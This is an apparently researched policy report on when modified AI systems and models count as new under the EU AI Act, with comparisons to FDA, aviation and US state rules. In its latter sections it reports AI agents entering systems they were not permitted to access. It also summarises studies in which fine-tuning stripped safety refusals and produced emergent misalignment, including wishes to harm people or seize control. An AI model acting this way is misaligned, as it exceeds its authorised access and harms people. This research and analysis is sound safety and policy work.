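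Using the same model to choose existing employees for promotion is easier to classify. The vendor assessed the model for outside applicants, and CERRE treats promotion as a separate use within Annex III. In CERRE's version, the retailer also adds staff data and a feature that analyses video recordings, and the combination is likely to be a substantial modification. The new purpose would probably be enough without the technical changes, because CERRE thinks one can assume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial.

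A smaller extension is harder to judge. If the retailer starts using the software for all its vacancies, this looks like a change of purpose on the wording alone, even though the software is still used for recruitment. The original purpose mentioned entry-level shop jobs, and the legal definition of purpose includes the specific context of use. The existing tests also become weaker evidence, because results for shop applicants reveal little about how the model ranks accountants. CERRE wants official guidance on how large such an extension has to be before it counts as a change of purpose.

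Suppose the software runs on a language model and the HR department edits only the system prompt, telling the model to favour applicants without employment gaps. The weights stay the same, but the ranking may now disadvantage people who took time off to raise children. Article 3(23) does not limit the test to changes in weights or code. CERRE includes system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can affect compliance, and the same reasoning should cover a prompt that alters who gets an interview. The edit could well be a substantial modification if the vendor had not planned for it.

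CERRE also considers a case in which HR staff use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. By providing these settings, the vendor has arguably foreseen that customers will use them, but it may not have tested every combination.

### Avoiding the test by changing only the prompt

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) expect some companies to exploit the difference between prompts and training. A deployer that wants a system to behave differently may rewrite its prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that the change is too small to count as a substantial modification. The effect may be the same, but fine-tuning usually involves a further training run and more examples. The deployer has a financial reason to change the prompts, since a substantial modification would make the deployer the system's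 provider. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs.

The deployer's argument is weak as an interpretation of the law, because the definition concerns what a change does, whatever the method. It may work better in practice, because fine-tuning leaves behind a dataset and a new set of weights, whereas an employee can rewrite a prompt in minutes and an authority may never hear of it. Prompt changes are not always minor, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests of safety reminders showed. Still, Yew and colleagues were predicting from incentives and from how companies had behaved under other laws, and they acknowledged little documented evidence of companies avoiding the AI Act in these ways.

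They also describe how an original provider can shed its duties by defining its system's purpose so narrowly that customers who do anything else with it become providers themselves. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would make this harder. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples or general marketing promote them.

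### Whether a changed system is still the same system

Ferrario sees the Act's test as raising the old philosophical question of how much a thing can change before it becomes a different thing. Ferrario's answer adapts a theory of human-made objects by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, which puts more weight on an object's function than on its parts. In Ferrario's account, an AI system remains the same system if three things stay constant: its function, the requirements that define when it is working properly (its "trustworthiness profile"), and how well it meets them overall (its "trustworthiness level").

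In one of Ferrario's examples, a hospital uses software to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, and the patient data no longer resemble the data used in development. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month and adds constraints to reduce differences by age, as well as a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

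Ferrario's criteria support the clinicians' view, unless the provider had planned for the changes. The new constraints and explanations changed the requirements, so stable accuracy is not enough to decide the question.

The Act does not define when two Annex III systems in use at the same time count as the same system. In the example, the provider has sold licences to twelve institutions. If engineers at each one adjust their own copy, a fault at one hospital may or may not require corrections at the others, and test results from one copy may not hold for the rest.

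Ferrario suggests combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into one overall rating with a few broad levels. Under this approach, the provider should consider a reassessment if the system drops to a lower level. Small changes within a level would not count, which would prevent false alarms.

In Ferrario's framework, gains on one measure can hide losses on another. Recruitment software could become more accurate overall but less fair to older applicants, and its level might not change. The AI Act's requirements don't allow gains in one area to offset losses in another, just as an aircraft manufacturer cannot make up for an unsafe fuel tank with a stronger wing. Ferrario presents the framework as a conceptual aid, not a validated procedure, and would require providers to declare and justify how they weight the measures.

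### The tests for machinery and digital products

Two other EU laws have their own tests for substantial modifications. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers the safety of machines, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices.

| Law | What makes a change substantial | What if the manufacturer planned for it? |
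|---|---|---|
| AI Act | It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose | Not substantial |
| Machinery Regulation | It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk | Not substantial |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose | Draft guidance considers whether the original risk assessment anticipated the risk |

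A change can be substantial under one law but not another. Retraining that makes a recruitment model less accurate for older applicants may be substantial under the AI Act, but it creates no physical hazard or security weakness. A software update that makes a warehouse robot move faster could be substantial under the Machinery Regulation even though the robot still does the same job. The machinery test is probably the easiest of the three to apply, because engineers can spot new physical hazards more easily than unfair rankings or poor human oversight.

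The European Union's Omnibus removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly, and requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The AI Act articles that the Commission must carry over do not include Articles 25 or 43, so the Machinery Regulation's own test will presumably determine when a machine with AI safety functions needs a new assessment.

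The Commission has drafted guidance on how to apply the Cyber Resilience Act's test to software updates. Under the draft, companies should consider, among other things, whether an update opens new routes for attackers or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. The draft includes worked examples of substantial and non-substantial updates.

The AI Act had no counterpart to this by mid-2026. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 concern only whether a system is high-risk. In June, CERRE described the guidelines on substantial modification as still forthcoming. It recommended that they list examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance on medical device software does.

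### Changes agreed in advance

Some AI systems keep learning automatically after release. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed them. Retraining a model by hand every year seems to fall outside this exemption, but the provider can still argue that it had planned the change. For medical devices that keep learning, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes the combined effect of the AI Act and the EU's device rules as unclear.

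Ferrario considers it unrealistic to expect providers to anticipate every permissible change, especially with generative AI. In one of CERRE's variants, for example, the recruitment vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its software with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. A vendor can foresee wanting to do this, but it cannot assess a model that doesn't exist yet. At best, it can commit in advance to tests that any replacement must pass.

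The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses that approach for medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device itself. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

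- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, including the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when an adult patient in intensive care is getting worse. Its plan allows yearly retraining on data from more hospitals, but the company may release a new version only if it detects at least 90% of emergencies in a fixed test and at least 85% in every age group. One year the retrained model detects 92% overall but only 81% among patients over 80. The company cannot release it under the plan, even though it meets the overall minimum.

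The plan would not cover using the software for children or having it recommend drug doses, because neither change is in it. The FDA's ordinary rules apply to such changes and may require a new application. A plan also cannot authorise a change in the device's intended use.

Unlike the AI Act's exemption, the FDA's plans can cover updates that engineers make by hand as well as automatic learning. The FDA also reviews each plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas a recruitment software vendor under the AI Act would write and assess its own plan.

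Under aviation's changed product rule, by contrast, planning a change earlier does not put it in a lower class. Lengthening a fuselage is a significant change even if the manufacturer planned it from the start, and the authority considers the actual design when the manufacturer proposes it. That gives the authority better information than a plan written years earlier could. Such a review would be slow for software that changes every few weeks, though, and an advance plan sets the pass marks before anyone has seen the results, so a company cannot lower them to fit a disappointing update.

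Even a good plan can miss effects outside the system it covers. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses the estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third's results to help allocate beds.

The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer data, as its plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But a given risk score now corresponds to a different group of patients than it did when the other vendors tested their systems. The ward alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it, and perhaps none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification. An aircraft manufacturer would have to check the whole aircraft for such effects, including parts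 it had not altered. In the hospital, each vendor has assessed only its own system, and CERRE finds it unclear how the Act divides responsibility among them.

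## When a modified general-purpose model counts as a new model

The test for modified high-risk systems depends heavily on a system's intended purpose. It would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model because, as CERRE notes, the intended purpose of general-purpose AI can be difficult to discern. According to the AI Act's preamble, developers may modify or fine-tune such models "into new models", but the Act does not specify when a modified model counts as new.

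The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap with one rule for the company that made the model and another for everyone else. The Commission approved the text on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission's web page for the guidelines listed no revised version in May 2026.

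Both rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable and so carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models.

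### The original provider's own changes

For the original provider, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by a contractor on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. The rule sets no upper limit on this work, so the European Commission would still regard the result as the same model even if the provider used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

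The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A provider's own quantised copy is evidently the same model. Other cases are less clear. A small student model that the provider distils from a large one has different weights and often a different structure, but it may also count as the same model because it too comes from the provider's later work. A second large pre-training run presumably starts a new lifecycle, though outsiders cannot tell from a version number whether a provider has done one.

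The provider's changes never create a new model, so a new version keeps the model's legal status and the provider's duties continue. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout the lifecycle. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. It cannot assume that the old risk assessment still holds for a new version. The voluntary Code of Practice has a separate test for when a provider can rely on an earlier model's assessment.

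A model can also move into a stricter class without becoming a new model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning likely counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because the Act's preamble lists it among the activities that count. If a provider trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and take on the duties for systemic risk.

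A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. Extensive retraining could well be such a change, so the exemption is not necessarily permanent.

### Changes by someone else

The European Commission regards someone who modifies another provider's general-purpose model (a "downstream modifier") as the new version's provider only when the changes significantly alter how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. One sign of such a change, which the Commission calls an "indicative criterion", is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

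Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that factors other than the one-third compute threshold could also make a change significant. The European Commission's FAQ is more categorical. It describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass that threshold. The two documents could lead to different conclusions about a company that strips out a model's safety training, which might significantly alter the systemic risk but would use far too little compute to pass the threshold.

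It can also be unclear who made the change. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the customer chooses the data but the developer usually keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If the Commission attributed the change to the developer, the result would not count as a new model, even after a very large training run.

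### Working out one-third

The guidelines include a formula for estimating the training compute of many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 14.3 trillion tokens would have used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one-third of that is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

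To exceed this threshold, a modifier that kept the model the same size would have to train it on about 4.8 trillion more tokens. One of the Commission's worked examples uses H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes training achieves half that speed. At this rate, the extra training would take 1,000 chips about 47 days.

The software firm with the clinic assistant, by contrast, might fine-tune the same model on 100 million tokens of medical questions and answers. That takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/50,000 of the threshold. By this measure the firm would not become the model's provider, even if the training led the model to answer many requests it used to refuse. The firm could still be the provider of a high-risk system.

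Many modifiers do not know how much compute the original developer used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know this and cannot estimate it, the European Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. The table compares these thresholds with those in the Commission's April 2025 draft.

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows the original compute | Substitute threshold | Threshold in the April 2025 draft |
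|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no systemic risk | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²¹ |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, systemic risk | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²¹ for the general duties, 3.3 × 10²⁴ for those on systemic risk |

For the smaller model, the substitute is one-sixtieth of the ordinary threshold. A company that used 10²³ FLOP to change it would exceed the threshold only if it did not know how much compute the original training used. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for that figure or estimate it, and the Commission accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%. It is still odd that the same change can put a company in a different legal position depending on what it knows about the original training.

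The rules for counting compute also depend on whether a model carries systemic risk. If it does not, only compute that directly updates its weights counts. For a model with systemic risk, the total also includes compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of that data. The total excludes safety testing and the original training of a teacher model used in distillation. A developer can therefore distill from a teacher that took a great deal of compute to train without adding that compute to the student's total.

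### What a modifier has to do if it becomes a provider

All providers of general-purpose models have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build systems on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

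For a downstream modifier, these four duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document what it changed and which new data it used, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the new data. It does not have to reconstruct how the original developer trained the model, which it often could not do.

If the modifier releases its version under a genuinely free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and other required information, it is exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model carries systemic risk.

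If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The guidelines do not restrict these further duties to the modification. The April 2025 draft required a new assessment of the whole modified model, taking account of any available information about the original. The final text omits that sentence, but assessing only the modification would make little sense, because a model's ability to help someone build a weapon depends on everything it has learned, and new training can make older knowledge easier to use.

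### What the Commission changed after its April 2025 draft

Under the draft in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), some of a provider's own modifications would also have produced "distinct models". The Commission proposed a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the 10²² FLOP at which it then planned to presume a model was general-purpose. For the duties on systemic risk, a modification also had to change that risk significantly. The draft presumed such a change above about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller modifications would have produced another version of the same model.

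Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the draft guidelines, this training would have created a distinct model if the original provider did it, and an outside company that did it would have become a provider. Under the final guidelines, the original provider would still have the same model, and an outside company would have used less than one four-hundredth of the threshold for becoming a provider.

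*Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, April 2025) said that no publicly available model met the draft's thresholds for modifications. This is plausible for the higher threshold but doubtful for the lower one, since 10 billion tokens is not an unusually large amount of additional training.

Under the draft guidelines, a distinct model would have needed its own documentation, summary of training content and assessment of systemic risk. The final guidelines no longer require the original provider to restart this process formally. The practical difference may be smaller than it seems, because the draft also allowed for a new risk assessment when a change produced only a new version of the same model, and the final text requires continuous assessment. But a fixed threshold for a new model would have given outsiders a clear occasion to ask for a new assessment.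 Under a continuous duty, the provider has much more say over when a thorough assessment is due.

The Commission also dropped a safeguard for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Under the draft, a modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and the modifier knew, or should have known, the original compute. The draft included this rule because nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk.

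Without that condition, a modifier can take a model over the threshold while using less than a third of the original compute. If the original used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the modifier adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though the modifier used only a sixth of the original compute. The same can happen with any model originally trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the one-third criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, but the draft's condition would have been easier to apply.

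### Why the Commission chose a compute threshold

The European Commission wanted to give companies legal certainty and let most of them build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. Many of these companies are small, and checking a compute figure takes them less work than proving that a model's capabilities have not changed significantly. In the consultation, the Commission described capability benchmarks as too immature to classify models reliably. It called compute an imperfect proxy but the best measure available for legal certainty, which is a separate question from how well compute tracks changes in safety.

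The Commission also cites its Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. By this reasoning, minor changes should not make a company a provider. Above the one-third threshold, the Commission thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the systemic risk would change, so the modifier should take over as provider. This seems to imply that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, even though there are far more of them.

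Training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. Under a fixed compute threshold, modifiers of large models would therefore reach the threshold sooner, even if they used no more data than anyone else. Changing to a relative threshold avoids this, and the European Commission presents it as treating models equally, whatever their number of parameters.

The more data the original developer used, the more a modifier can add before passing the one-third threshold and becoming a provider. The guidelines' annex includes a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, and one with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion. A modifier would have to add more than 12 trillion tokens to pass the threshold for the first model, and more than 4 trillion for the second.

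### The same change with two legal results

Suppose the original provider and an outside company each further train the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model on the same 5 trillion tokens, in the same way. Both use about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and could end up with nearly identical weights. The original provider's result counts as the same model, while the outside company probably becomes the provider of a new one. By contrast, aviation's criteria for a significant change concern the aircraft, and the AI Act's own test for high-risk systems applies regardless of who makes the change.

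The difference is arguably justified. The original provider already has duties for the model and knows how it was trained, so regulators can hold it to account under its existing legal status. The outside company has no such duties unless the law makes it a provider.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside company's change stays below the one-third threshold. Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settles who must ensure that the modified model complies. By implication, the original provider remains responsible, even though it didn't make the change and the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell it about the change. One exception may be when the modifier sells the modified model under its own name. If nobody updates the documentation, companies that build on the modified model may never learn that its biases and risks are different.

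Orrick recommends that providers address this in their contracts, for instance by requiring customers to report modifications and allow audits, or by limiting what they may change. Such terms are difficult to combine with an open-source licence, which must let anyone modify the model freely for the model to qualify for the Act's exemptions, although the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Once the weights are public, the original developer may also not know who has modified the model or have a contract with them.

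### What counts as a model

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model with certain properties, but it does not define "AI model", as Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found roughly twice as many definitions of AI systems as of AI models, and many of the model definitions described a model only by its relation to a system. As a result, it can be unclear whether a company has modified the model or only the system around it.

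For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture (the structure of the network), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, fine-tuning would change the model, while a new system prompt or output filter would change only the system.

A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components of the app had led the model to produce the material.

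The proposed definition would help to identify which test applies to a change, but not when one model becomes another. Read literally, it might count any adjustment of the weights, however small, as a new model. The Commission's lifecycle rule, by contrast, treats the original provider's later changes as part of the same model. A regulator that adopted the definition would still need a separate rule for how much the parameters could change before the model needed a new assessment.

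### Proposals for regulating downstream developers

Before the Commission published its draft, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) set out three broad options for policymakers: regulate downstream developers directly, require the original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, or rely on other tools such as voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

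Direct regulation puts the duty on the downstream developer who modifies the model. That developer might have to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, for example. But downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, and many do not know enough about the original model to assess it properly.

The original developers have more resources and information than downstream developers. They can build in safeguards or restrict some modifications, but they cannot predict everything that others will do with the model. A duty to prevent misuse could also make them too restrictive. If their safeguards failed, a regulator with no powers over downstream developers could not intervene directly.

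Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and duties on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They also recommend that governments keep monitoring downstream developers and be ready to regulate those that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

The Commission's one-third criterion is a form of direct regulation, but it currently applies to almost nobody. Williams and colleagues also warn that a criterion based on compute misses modifications that use little compute but raise risk. A tougher rule for all modifiers would catch more of these, but it would also burden thousands of harmless projects. Their emphasis on the original developer is therefore sensible for models available only through an online service, where the developer can monitor or refuse fine-tuning, but less convincing for models with public weights.

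### Modified models under California and New York law

California's AI law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later used another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the law would begin to apply to it.

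Unlike the Commission's guidelines, SB 53 places a specific duty on developers that modify their own models. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, so each developer can set its own threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

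SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that uses 10²⁴ operations to fine-tune another company's frontier model appears to fall outside the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, including in its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its general approach to modified versions.

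### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of some older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. These channels could help it discover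 undocumented modifications. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers and concerned safety, copyright and transparency.

Providers that have not signed the Code of Practice may receive more requests, including for details of how they have modified their models over the whole lifecycle. The Commission expects to know less about how these companies comply.

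In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was responding to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained access to systems they were not supposed to enter. The Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU.

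Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office was investigating both companies by mid-October, and adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The lifecycle rule could matter to that dispute. If an agent ran on an unreleased version of a model already on the EU market, the Commission could argue that both versions were the same model and that the provider's duties covered both. Its argument would be weaker if the version came from a new pre-training run and the company had not yet put that model on the market.

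## Whether the compute spent on a change measures its effect on safety

A compute threshold can separate safe modifications from risky ones only if small amounts of further training have small effects. The Commission presented its one-third criterion only as a sign of significant change, and did not claim that this condition holds. But an outside company that uses less than a third of the original model's training compute will usually avoid a provider's duties, however its training changed the model.

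The compute spent on a change could measure one kind of effect on safety but not another. Williams and colleagues note that a modifier can raise risk either by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. A model can stop refusing harmful requests without learning anything new, so the evidence on behaviour and the evidence on capability need to be considered separately.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

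In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary public data. One dataset, Alpaca, consists of general instructions with helpful answers. Before and after the training, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

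One pass through Alpaca raised the rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing 250 safety examples into the data limited GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better. Bigger adjustments at each training step generally made the damage worse, although they add no compute. Extra passes through the data, which do add compute, did not necessarily make it worse.

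Those models are old now, and later results are more mixed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with four different settings, then asked each version 1,840 unsafe questions. By the end of training, the two eight-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers about as often as before. The smallest model got worse, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had started with a high rate of harmful answers, improved. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and recovered later. Stopping early would therefore have used less compute but could have produced a less safe model.

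*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* also found little change on average. Fourteen medical models and their general counterparts did not differ significantly in how often they broke safety rules, and only seven of the medical models did better. But individual models can change a lot even when the average change is near zero. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse than the original on every safety measure.

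Training with more cautious settings does not reliably prevent such changes. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeated the training with such settings on the model that had changed most, a small version of Google's Gemma 3. The model's compliance with adversarial requests still shifted significantly.

Training runs that use the same compute can also produce models with different harmfulness scores by chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 saved versions of two models. Scores differed even between versions with the same data and settings but a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Part of the difference may be measurement noise, since scores also moved when the researchers changed how randomly the models chose their words.

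### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In a 2025 study that *Nature* later published, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security weaknesses. The model learned to write insecure code, but its answers on unrelated subjects also began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. A version they fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect, which they called emergent misalignment.

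The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a 20% rate of misaligned answers on eight questions that the original team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but a 6% rate on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how widespread the behaviour was.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in fields other than coding. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to prevent by inspecting the training data.

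Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to subtract the general effect of fine-tuning. The models then completed 240 sentences, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

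GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both runs. Three more showed it in one run, and the rest in neither. Larger models were more susceptible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested, including the newer GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. The two results are compatible because the Qwen models it tested are large, with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

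Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the effect to training for too long, which they consider avoidable. In five of the seven affected runs, they could have stopped before misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They could not choose a stopping point for GPT-4o, so they reduced the size of the training adjustments to 3% of the original setting. That removed about three-quarters of the misalignment, with the same examples and essentially the same compute. A developer still has to test for misalignment to know whether either remedy has worked.

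#### How much compute this took

The Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives a rough figure for the DeepSeek experiment. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which V3.1 descends, gives 14.8 trillion training tokens. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples. If each example was 1,000 tokens long, which is generous for a short piece of code, the sums are:

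- original training: 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- one-third of that: 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- fine-tuning: 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 5.4 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The fine-tuning took about 1/900,000 of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Even if the examples had been ten times as long, it would have taken 1/90,000.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A threshold low enough to cover the insecure-code version would also cover the secure-code version, which used about the same compute, and almost every other fine-tuned model. It would also cover the open models that were trained on the insecure code without becoming misaligned.

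The Commission's criterion is meant to help determine whether a model's systemic risk rose significantly, and the experiment doesn't show that it did. A model can start writing threatening sentences without becoming able to do large-scale harm. Lost safeguards matter most in a model that already has dangerous abilities, because its refusals may be the main thing preventing misuse. The premise is therefore false for behaviour, but how much that matters depends on what the model could already do.

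### Large gains in capability from a small share of the compute

Compute used to be a better guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and more pre-training consistently produced stronger models. Developers now rely much more on distillation, on training data that other models generate, and on reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason.

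The details that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published about its R1 reasoning model show how little compute the last of these can take. DeepSeek started from the base version of V3 and used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that developing R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on H800s. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only by reinforcement learning, took 101,000 of these, creating training data took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. The total is about 5% of the 2.788 million H800 chip-hours that DeepSeek's V3 report gives for the full training of V3, the earlier model. R1-Zero alone took 3.6% as many chip-hours as V3.

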